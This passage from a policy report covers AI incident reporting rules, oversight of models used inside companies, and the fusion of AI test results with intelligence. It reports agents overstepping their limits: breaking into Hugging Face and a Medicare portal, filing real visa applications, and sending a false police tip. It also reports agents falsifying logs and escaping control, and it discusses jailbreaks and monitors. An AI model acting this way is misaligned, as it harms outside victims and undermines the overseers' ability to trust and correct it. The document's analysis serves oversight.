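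The duty also depends on the quality of the company's own assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to assess risks badly, or not at all, if the law requires reporting only when the company assesses a risk and sets no minimum standard for the assessment. SB 53 does require large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing the risks of internal use. But in August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

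The summaries are confidential, and only staff with a specific need to know may see them. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and instead required developers to send summaries to the emergency office. The statute expressly allows the state to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the federal government, but it does not list the internal-use summaries. CAISI, which has the staff to interpret them, may therefore never receive one.

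Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the breach of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law's separate rules on incidents. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

As written, the European Union's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers more of a model's life. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) describes evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle". According to the copy of the code published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, signatories must decide whether the risk is acceptable before proceeding with a model's development, release or use.

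The information the AI Office receives is more closely tied to the market. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories send it a report on a model's risks before placing the model on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that companies must go through the full risk process for major decisions such as a release or a significant update. OpenAI's prototype was not meant for the market, so the AI Office might never have received a report on it.

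The Act also may not cover such a model at all. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages that guide how courts read a law, can exempt a model that a company develops for itself. According to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the exemption applies only if the company uses the model purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, and if people's rights aren't affected. The same recital keeps models with systemic risk under the relevant obligations, so a developer would be unwise to rely on the exemption. A prototype that broke into another company would be very unlikely to qualify anyway, but the Commission might not learn that the prototype existed until the break-in.

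Britain has no such right to information, but companies have let AISI examine part of the problem by attacking their internal monitors, the systems that check for misbehaviour by models inside the company. AISI published early lessons from this work in July.

### What changes after release

A released model can become more dangerous even if the developer doesn't change it. Someone may connect it to new tools, such as a payment system or better hacking software. Attackers also get better at defeating safeguards, so safeguards that passed a test could fail a month later. In February 2026 AISI described an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards for many different requests. The method worked against the best-defended systems.

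Some developers of open-weight models try to prevent misuse by leaving dangerous material out of the original training data. AISI tested this method on models that work with proteins and reported in October that it was effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", which is further training on a smaller set of examples. A test on release day would correctly find that such a model lacked the dangerous knowledge, but someone with the right data might still be able to add it afterwards.

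One model can also weaken the protections around another. Some developers of specialised biological tools restrict access to approved researchers. AISI has tested whether coding agents can rebuild such tools from a published paper. If they can, these restrictions will offer less protection as coding models improve.

SB 53 mostly covers changes that the developer makes. It requires a new public report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model, and largely lets the developer define that term in its own framework. It does not require a new report when a private individual fine-tunes an open-weight model.

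A government can still learn a lot about a model after release without the company's data. It can download open-weight models and test them. AISI and the American centre did this jointly with Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks. A government can also buy an ordinary subscription to a closed model and repeat its safeguard tests after each update. It can also study what people build. AISI analysed 177,000 publicly available tools for AI agents to see what tasks people were giving agents. A rise in tools that let agents make payments, for example, would be a reason to look more closely at fraud.

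These methods show what people could do with a model and sometimes what they are building, but not how many people tried to misuse it, which accounts they used or how often the safeguards stopped them. The developer of a closed model has much of that information, but nobody has it for an open-weight model running on private computers. Open-weight models are now only months behind closed ones.

### Remedies and their costs

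The easiest remedy would be for a company to send an institute a short, confidential notice when it starts internally using a model more capable than any it has released. The institute could then ask to test the model. Companies would worry about leaks, since a list of every developer's best unreleased models would be valuable to rivals and foreign spies. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports that companies can anonymise and combine. That protects the companies, but an institute can't follow up an anonymous report by asking for access to the model.

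To be useful, a notice would also have to describe how the model was trained and list the safeguards that were off. OpenAI's prototype was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a rule based on size would not have singled it out. It differed in its training, which made it unusually persistent and good at working with other agents.

Embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company and can see its systems, could ask about such things. The closest example is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, although it began only after the event. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. They obtained about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. The records were so long that the researchers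 had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they considered often unreliable.

OpenAI let the investigators look at events from 26 June to 13 July, but not at the signs in May or at how it had handled the incident. It could also remove non-public information from their report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It stands by its conclusions, but says that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about the text. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised the report to Mission Local but said it hardly touched on "OpenAI's organizational failures".

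An evaluator on site on 27 June might have taken the alarm more seriously than the on-call staff did. But an evaluator who needs the company's permission to tell anyone can do little more than argue with the company. Government evaluators would need the right to report a danger to their own institute without the company's approval. The company could still control what the public sees, which would protect most of its commercial secrets. The security risk would remain, since a foreign intelligence service could recruit any additional person given access to unreleased models. METR, which has called for independent inquiries with deep access into the causes of such incidents, acknowledges that these inquiries could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports.

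With continuous access, an institute could test each new version of a model, during training and after release, instead of only one version. This would catch gradual changes, but it would also mean running dangerous models more often and in more places. AISI's incident this summer shows the risk. The agents ran on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and one invented online identities to pose as a human. Kanishka Narayan said that the actions failed and that AISI stopped them quickly. Retesting released models with their safeguards on is much less risky and seems a sensible place to start.

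Testers can't estimate how many people would use a model for an attack, but usage telemetry, meaning data on how people use the model, would help. A developer could report how many accounts it blocked each week for attempted hacking, which would at least show whether the number of attackers was rising. These counts would miss attackers the company hadn't noticed, and would be hard to compare between companies that block accounts for different reasons. Counts reveal far less about customers than their conversations would, and a government should have to give a specific reason before it asks for more.

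Companies could share alarms from their internal tests in the same way. An institute that received every alarm would have too many to handle, so it would need a rule, such as reporting any case in which an agent reaches the internet without permission. That rule would have required OpenAI to report in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. The records behind the alarms must also be reliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, so a developer has to store its logs where the agents can't alter them.

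Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, responded to the summer's incidents by calling for real-time oversight and warned that detection after the fact "will not be enough". Real-time oversight of a test that runs day and night needs someone on duty who can stop it. An institute with embedded staff could ask the company who that person is and check that they have the authority to stop a run without waiting for a manager.

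## Who must report an AI incident, to whom and how fast

For most of 2026, companies that stopped a runaway AI agent decided for themselves whether to tell anyone, because few laws required a report and those that did set a high threshold for reporting. A reporting rule has to specify which events count, who must report them, who receives the report, and what the recipient can do about it. A short deadline achieves little if the rule gets any of these wrong.

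Incident reporting is narrower than information sharing. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop in May, describes information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. An incident report formally notifies a designated authority that a qualifying event has happened. A company can share a lot of safety knowledge without telling the government about a recent break-in.

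### The rules compared

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that these laws use essentially the same definition of an incident as California's but set a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days.

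The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay, but it does not set a deadline in days. The code of practice adds deadlines for its signatories, counted from when a developer learns that its model contributed to the incident.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, covers all kinds of cyber incidents. Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) describes a two-stage system in which an organisation must notify its regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and send a full report within 72 hours. The government proposed additions on AI in October 2026.

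| Rule | What counts | Who reports | To whom | How fast | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is in danger | The office can pass the report on; the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches |
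| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Essentially the same | Large frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The attorney general can seek penalties for breaches |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | Developers of models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | The Commission can demand information, evaluate the model, impose fines and restrict sales |
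| EU code of practice | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Developers that sign | As under the Act | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cyber breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm | As under the Act |
| UK Bill as introduced | Significant cyber incidents | Operators of essential services, data centres, digital and IT service providers | Regulator and NCSC | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Regulators can impose fines; ministers can order protective measures |
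| UK proposals of October 2026 | AI incidents and near misses, still to be defined | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Ministers could inspect AI companies and test their systems |
| US federal practices of October 2026 | Control incidents and near misses | Organisations training or evaluating agents | CAISSI and the National Security Agency | No legal deadline | The agencies can study the report |

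Most of California's definition covers only incidents that have already harmed somebody. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. State officials decided that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the definition, and Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far has clearly met it. New York's shorter deadline would therefore have made little difference to the incidents of 2026.

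The European definition may have the same gap, since the attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and shut down no power station. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack anyway, and that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The office can order an examination of the model, which Californian officials can't do when a report lacks detail. A company can therefore expect awkward questions from the office even when its duty to report was doubtful.

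### Britain's proposals and the victims of attacks

The British Bill mostly places duties on organisations that an attacker might target. In February 2026 Ben Spencer, an opposition spokesman, proposed an amendment under which their reports would state whether the incident involved a kind of failure that was new to the sector and materially involved machine learning (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). The amendment included failures whose effects somebody had prevented, so it would have captured some near misses.

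On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer an attack like the recent one on Australia's health system. The government said it would explore strengthening the Bill and look at how organisations could identify and report near misses. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) adds that AISI and the NCSC were working on how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents.

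Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that this contained "no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She said that even incident reporting was only under consideration, and that it might apply only to the "victims", meaning operators of essential services.

A week later the government tabled an amendment meant to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) and a consultation with industry would follow. If this is the clause that Smith described that week, it could apply to AI companies anywhere in the world. That would answer part of Polo's criticism, because ministers could then place duties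 on developers. But this power wouldn't oblige anyone to report anything until ministers used it.

Who reports matters because the victim and the developer have different information about the same incident. A hospital can see that somebody logged in with a stolen password, but usually can't tell whether it was a person or an agent. The developer has the agent's records but may not have read them. Hugging Face knew about the break-in before OpenAI did, but OpenAI worked out whose agents were responsible. If only victims had been required to report, the NCSC would have learned of an unexplained intrusion, and if only developers had been, it would have heard nothing until OpenAI recognised its own agents.

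Victims' reports would also leave out much of the economy. Lord Birt, a member of the House of Lords, objects that the Bill covers only 12 infrastructure sectors, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The NCSC receives reports alongside the regulators, but the Bill as introduced doesn't make AISI a recipient. Lord Tarassenko has proposed amendments on statutory powers for AISI. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' changes to the Bill on 24 November and that the Lords were due to take it up again on 7 December.

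### What Washington asks for

No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that an agent has escaped containment. Criminal law isn't much of a substitute. The main computer crime statute requires proof that somebody intentionally gained access, and it's hard to identify that person when an agent acts by itself.

In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force of federal officials, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to remedy any harm. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that the task force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, told CNBC on 12 October that companies had to notify the government when problems arose. He said the government would not just "sit around and wait for the companies", and he wanted a way to check their claims, possibly through independent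 auditors.

A few days later, at its first formal meeting, the Force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing the process. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes the job as building a way for developers to flag breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Until Michael finishes, "immediately" has no defined starting point and "must" has no obvious legal force. The choice of department could also affect how much information companies volunteer. Anthropic's lawyers may well hesitate to send a candid account of a failure to the department that designated the company a supply chain risk in March.

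A federal statute could settle this, but one seems unlikely soon. A draft bill from June would have adopted transparency rules similar to California's and New York's and blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that House Democrats had signalled strong opposition and that Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical. The bill would also have stopped states from lowering the threshold for what counts as an incident, which is the part of their laws that most needs changing.

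### The definition of a control incident

On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates civilian cyber defence, published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. The agencies define a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies (which can be implicit), controls or security measures their operator imposed to limit the task or keep humans in charge. A control near miss falls short of that but carries an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident.

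In an ordinary cyber incident, a computer system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem and there may be no outside victim. National Law Review lists some of the agencies' examples from outside cybersecurity, such as an agent that makes unauthorised payments, contacts outsiders, or moves machinery without approval.

In one example, Anthropic set a test model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had never been compromised. A definition that required a hacked computer would miss this case, but the agencies' definition seems to cover it because the model left the practice environment without anyone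 telling it to.

An action is not "uninstructed" if the direction came from the operator or from "any adversarial source". The definition therefore excludes incidents caused primarily by a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that the agent reads, or by a backdoor that someone planted in the model. It also excludes deliberate misuse, which may well rule out the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The Force's demand, by contrast, covers hacks and jailbreaks as well, so the same event could be reportable to one part of the US government but fall outside the definition that another part uses.

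The distinction is useful for research, because a model that ignores its limits needs a different remedy from one that an attacker has hijacked. It works less well as a trigger for an urgent report. On the first day, the company may know only that an agent went somewhere it shouldn't have. Finding out whether hidden text sent it there could take weeks, and requiring the company to classify the event first gives it an excuse to wait. A better trigger would be something staff can see at once, such as an agent reaching an outside system without permission. The company could work out the cause and correct the category later.

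The practices also offer little guidance to organisations whose systems agents compromise. TechRadar's contributor from Mitiga objects that the document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and none of the known victims was doing either. He also notes that its monitoring advice omits the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts inside a customer's systems. The document does tell developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through to reach its final target. It also recommends that, after meeting any legal duties, developers voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and a security centre at the NSA, and explain why the agent acted as it did.

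### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, by emailing a general public inbox. The story was in the news by 23 September.

Fischer and Presta put the gap between discovery and notice at a month, which places the discovery around 10 August. On that estimate the 84 days divide as follows:

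- about 53 days in which OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done
- about 31 days in which OpenAI knew and investigated but didn't tell Australia.

Any time the email sat unread would add to the delay. OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

A reporting deadline would have helped with the second period. If they had applied, California's 15-day deadline would have required a report by about day 68, and New York's 72-hour deadline by day 56. The first stage of the British system, a 24-hour notice, seems best suited to the problem because it requires only basic facts about the organisation, the affected service and the incident. OpenAI could have sent that notice on day 54 and continued investigating.

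No deadline of this kind shortens the first 53 days, because the deadline runs from discovery. A company that rarely reads its agents' records will rarely have anything to report, and will still be complying with the law. To shorten this period, a rule would have to make companies check those records. It could, for instance, give them seven days to review the records of any run in which an agent had a route to the internet. Together with a 24-hour notice, that would cut the longest delay to eight days, provided the review caught the problem. The reviews would take a lot of staff time, or would rely on AI readers that can make mistakes.

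The late notice may also have put evidence at risk. TechRadar's contributor points out that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. If the Australian agency did the same, it had six days after the email arrived to save its records of 18 June.

None of the laws in the table clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia about the break-in. Even if it had met the Californian or European definition of a reportable incident, the report would have gone to officials in Sacramento or Brussels, who would have needed to pass it on to Australia.

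### Other delays, and the 70-day median

In July another Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic took 72 days to detect this, which accounted for nearly all the time before it told the department in early October. The police criticised the delay. The State Department forms suggest a similar problem. The model submitted applications in May and again in August, so either nobody had noticed the earlier ones or the attempt to stop them had failed. Anthropic itself reported that episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

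Google's case is harder to date. Its Gemini model hacked three companies in May during an outside laboratory's test. TechRadar's contributor writes that Google took roughly four months to confirm this. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. Neither account gives the date Google learned of the breach. If it was in July, both figures could be right, and about half the delay would be Google's choice.

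Companies can move much faster. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face within about a day of realising that its agents were responsible. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and called in the police, so the story was going to come out. In the Medicare, Philadelphia and Gemini cases, the developer had more control over when anyone heard about the incident.

Manifold Security, which sells AI security, has compiled a list of 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*

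The figure is plausible given the cases above, but it is a poor measure of how long companies hide what they know. It counts from the agent's action, so it includes the time before anyone noticed. It stops at public disclosure, so a company that privately told its government on the second day could still count as slow. Companies also tend to disclose several incidents at once after an internal review, so the 59 delays aren't independent. Manifold also has a commercial interest in the subject.

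Another bias probably makes the median too short. The list can include only incidents that have been disclosed, and the slowest disclosures haven't happened yet. The median of 59 delays is the 30th shortest. If 20 more incidents from the same period are disclosed later, all with delays above 70 days, the median becomes the 40th shortest delay, which is at least as long as the 30th and probably longer.

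Manifold's findings on what disclosures contain are more useful to an AI institute. The exact model and version were disclosed for only 12% of the incidents, and a full account of the root cause for 24%. Testers who don't know which version was involved can't easily repeat the behaviour or check that the developer has fixed it. A reporting form could include fields for both the version and the root cause, and allow "not yet known" in the first notice.

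Some events don't need an urgent report. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had unexpectedly used two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and data from the Census Bureau. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reports that the agents read only public information and that OpenAI found no sign of a compromise at the SEC. An agent's unexpected visit to a public website may reveal a weakness in its controls, so it is worth recording, but a monthly summary would be enough. If a duty officer received a report of every such visit within 24 hours, the officer would soon stop reading the reports carefully.

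### One entry point, with copies to those who need them

If an agent built by a Californian company ran on servers in one country and broke into a hospital in another, the incident could prompt reports to the Office of Emergency Services, New York's new office, the AI Office, CISA, CAISSI, the NSA and the hospital's own government. The staff writing these reports would also be trying to contain the agent. A single entry point would let them write one notice and return to containing it.

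Lord Birt has proposed something like this for Britain, an Office for Cyber Resilience that would replace a patchwork of regulators. The government has so far rejected a single regulator, but it could still create a single entry point, since one office could receive the form and another could enforce the law. Michael's process could serve the same purpose in the United States if the other agencies agree to accept its reports as their own.

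The drawback of a single reporting office is that if it loses a report, no other agency has a copy. A central collection of every developer's recent failures would also interest foreign spies. Automatically sending copies to several agencies at once reduces the first risk and saves time. If three offices in turn each take three days to read a report and forward it by hand, the last recipient gets it nine days late, which is longer than the eight days British departments now take to fix a known weakness.

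The British Bill already requires reports to go to the NCSC as well as the regulators. Also sending AISI a copy of any report on an incident that may involve an AI agent would be a small change, and probably the easiest improvement Britain could make. AISI may have tested the model involved, and without a copy it would depend on the NCSC or the developer to tell it about the incident. Companies might worry that AISI would pass on to a regulator what they had told it in confidence, so AISI should not share their information with regulators unless they agree.

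Sharing across borders is harder. The British government wants to restrict international sharing under the Bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Britain could then pass on a report about a break-in at an Australian agency, but not one at an agency in Japan or India. A narrow exception for notifying victims would reveal little about anyone else.

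Each government would also need to publish a staffed contact point for such notices and have a way to confirm that they are real. An email from a stranger to a public inbox, saying that an AI system has broken into your computers and asking you to change your passwords, looks like fraud. Business Quarter reports that in a survey for Exclaimer, which sells email software, 46% of British adults had questioned whether a message they received was genuine.

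### Protection for those who report

Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew would help prevent the next incident, but would help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much. The federal practices call for thorough records and after-action reports but don't address legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review therefore advise companies to run investigations under counsel's direction where appropriate. That is sensible for a company but is likely to make reports slower and less frank.

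The Centre for the Governance of AI has recommended that reporting systems cover near misses and encourage early, candid reports. American aviation has done this since 1976 by letting pilots and controllers report mistakes confidentially to NASA instead of the aviation regulator. The regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

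A similar rule for AI could stop regulators and litigants from using a near-miss report against the company that filed it, as long as the company filed it within, say, 72 hours of discovering the near miss. The rule should protect the report but not the underlying facts, which investigators could still establish from logs and witnesses. Otherwise a company could shield a serious failure by reporting it first. The rule also shouldn't cover incidents that injured someone outside the company, since victims need to be able to seek compensation.

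Legal protection for companies does not help an employee whose managers have decided not to report. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who warn the authorities about certain dangers, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must also be catastrophic, unless the employee is reporting a breach of the Act itself. SB 53 would probably not have protected an ordinary engineer who came across the Medicare break-in in July and wrote to the Australian government.

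## Combining technical findings with secret intelligence

Governments use incident reports to learn what has already gone wrong. To warn of an attack before it happens, officials need to know what AI models can do and who plans to use them for harm. Intelligence fusion means combining technical findings about AI with secret intelligence on who might use it and how.

Technical findings or secret intelligence alone can mislead a minister. Tests of AI models can't identify attackers, and an intelligence officer may learn that a gang wants to attack hospitals but not know whether its AI tools are good enough. Agencies hear about many plots by people who lack the skill to carry them out, and analysts sensibly discount most of these plots. Discounting them becomes dangerous once a new model can supply the missing skill, and analysts may not realise this unless they talk to somebody who tests models.

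### From two reports to one assessment

Suppose AISI tests a newly published open-weight model. The model starts inside a simulated network and takes it over in 6 of 10 attempts. In the same week, an informant tells an intelligence agency that a criminal gang has bought stolen logins for 40 hospitals and is talking about using them within a month. The gang has never had anyone skilled enough to get far inside a network.

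The risk depends on several numbers, and no single body can estimate them all. The values in the table are invented.

| Question | Who can best estimate it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Will the gang go ahead this month? | Intelligence agency | 60% |
| How many hospitals would it attack? | Intelligence agency | 40 |
| Does a given stolen login still work? | NCSC and the hospitals | 50% |
| Can the gang take over a network from inside if nobody interferes? | AISI, with agency advice on the gang's skills | 60% with the model, 2% without |
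| Will the hospital's defenders fail to stop it? | NCSC | 30% |

With the model, the chance of success at any one hospital is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 9%. If the gang goes ahead and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.91⁴⁰, or about 98%. Multiplying by the 60% chance that the gang goes ahead gives 59%. Without the model, the same calculation gives about 7%. An analyst who had the informant's report but hadn't heard about AISI's test would therefore underestimate the danger by a factor of about eight.

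The calculation can also help officials decide what to find out next. If the model's true success rate were only 30%, the overall risk would still be about 50%. But if the chance that the gang goes ahead were 20% instead of 60%, the risk would fall to about 20%. A second informant would therefore be more useful than another week of tests. The independence assumption is optimistic, since hospitals that share software may all be breached or all withstand the attack. That would make a successful attack somewhat less likely but more damaging.

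A joint assessment for the health secretary could then read:

> A criminal gang probably intends to attack up to 40 hospitals within a month. At least one hospital will more likely than not lose control of its network. We are fairly confident that the gang can do the technical work, because it can download a model with the skills it lacks. We are less sure of its intentions, because our information about them comes from one source. We recommend that hospitals reset all staff logins this week. The instruction should go to every hospital in the country as a routine security notice, to protect the source.

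The assessment leaves out the test scores, which the minister doesn't need, and makes clear which claims are uncertain. If the reset disabled nine in ten of the working logins, the risk would drop from 59% to about 18%. Because of the remaining risk, the hospitals should also watch their networks closely that month.

Analysts who combine reports have to avoid counting the same fact twice. If an intelligence agency takes a gang more seriously because AISI called a model dangerous, and AISI called the model dangerous partly because gangs are interested in it, the two reports will seem to confirm each other. People who work together can catch this by asking where each judgement came from.

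Britain already does such work on terrorism through the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, which has brought together staff from the intelligence agencies, the police and government departments since 2003. The centre assesses what terrorists can do, what they intend and how soon they might act, and it sets the national threat level for international terrorism independently of ministers.

### AISI and its security partners

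The AI Security Institute's 2025 research agenda lists as partners the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the wider "national security community". The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so it can draw on intercepted communications as well as victims' reports. The defence laboratory belongs to the Ministry of Defence and has long experience of chemical and biological weapons. The Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government launched in 2024, links the security agencies with universities and companies to study how AI affects national security.

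The AI Security Institute says these partnerships give it insight into existing threats, which it uses to judge how a model's abilities could cause real harm. Its criminal misuse team works with the Home Office, national security partners and law enforcement to map how offenders might use AI. The team's findings are meant to help police forces decide where to put their staff. The team also planned to work with developers and law enforcement to study the requests that criminals actually make. That would give the government some direct evidence about attackers, which capability tests can't provide.

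The agenda mostly describes research in which intelligence shapes the tests and the results go back to the partners, which can take months. A case like the hospital example would require people who can compare a test result with an informant's report on the day it arrives. The agenda does not mention a standing team for this, though one may exist in secret. Peter Haigh partly did this in public when he commented on AISI's December results, combining them with the NCSC's knowledge of British networks.

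AISI's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 may have made it easier to combine its technical findings with secret intelligence. The Cabinet Office has long housed the Joint Intelligence Organisation, whose analysts use material from all the intelligence agencies to write assessments for ministers.

### TRAINS and the classified tests

The oldest joint arrangement in the United States is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The Department of Energy (2024) lists its founding members as experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and from the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. According to the trade association SIIA, the taskforce is chaired by the American centre, now called CAISI. PNNL (2024) reports that it was one of ten national laboratories that joined at the start. By May 2026, NIST counted participants from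 more than 10 agencies.

TRAINS covers nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, according to MeriTalk. It is better equipped to judge what a model can do than who might use it. A weapons scientist at a national laboratory can tell whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is right, which an ordinary tester cannot. But the scientist's secret knowledge doesn't show who wants to build a weapon, and the NSA is the only founding member with foreign intelligence collection as a main job.

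President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 put other agencies in charge of classified cyber testing. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA were to design the process and had only to consult the Commerce Department and NIST, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* reports that the NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". This helps combine technical findings with secret intelligence on cyber threats, because the NSA both intercepts foreign hackers' communications and judges the models they might use. However, the threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify.

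The NSA also has a security centre for AI. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), Trump gave defence, energy and intelligence leaders 120 days to form partnerships with willing AI companies through the centre. These may include sharing threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking models, and help with vetting employees. Their main purpose is to protect American AI from theft, including by distillation, in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers. Trump also told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting information on foreign AI that threatens US security. The memorandum's fifteen addressees do not include the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI.

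According to the National Law Review, the NSA's AI Security Center had become the Super Intelligence Security Center by October, and it worked with CAISSI and CISA to write the federal guidance on control incidents. The NSA centre and CAISSI therefore work together, at least on guidance.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Clayton oversees the US intelligence agencies and was previously a federal prosecutor in New York. The other leaders are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, federal personnel director Scott Kupor, and Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super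 Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Trump tasked the Super Intelligence Force with keeping America ahead in AI and coordinating the government's dealings with consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. It will also review AI risks and how companies report breaches, and recommend how federal agencies could respond better under existing law. Clayton said the Force had 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the federal government's proper role, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026). If the deadline runs from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. No findings appear to have become public by early December.

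Clayton is better placed than anyone at CAISSI to get threat reports from the CIA or the NSA. But a warning service needs regular joint assessments, and the published mandate doesn't assign anyone to produce them. The Force also has two aims that could conflict. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", and a warning that justified holding back an American model would increase that risk.

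The Justice Department has since set up its own task force, which includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes it as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. The task force coordinates investigations into the misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and others. FBI investigators may well be the first to learn which criminals are using a particular model, so this link could matter more for warnings than the Force's more prominent members do.

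### Clearances, computers and company secrets

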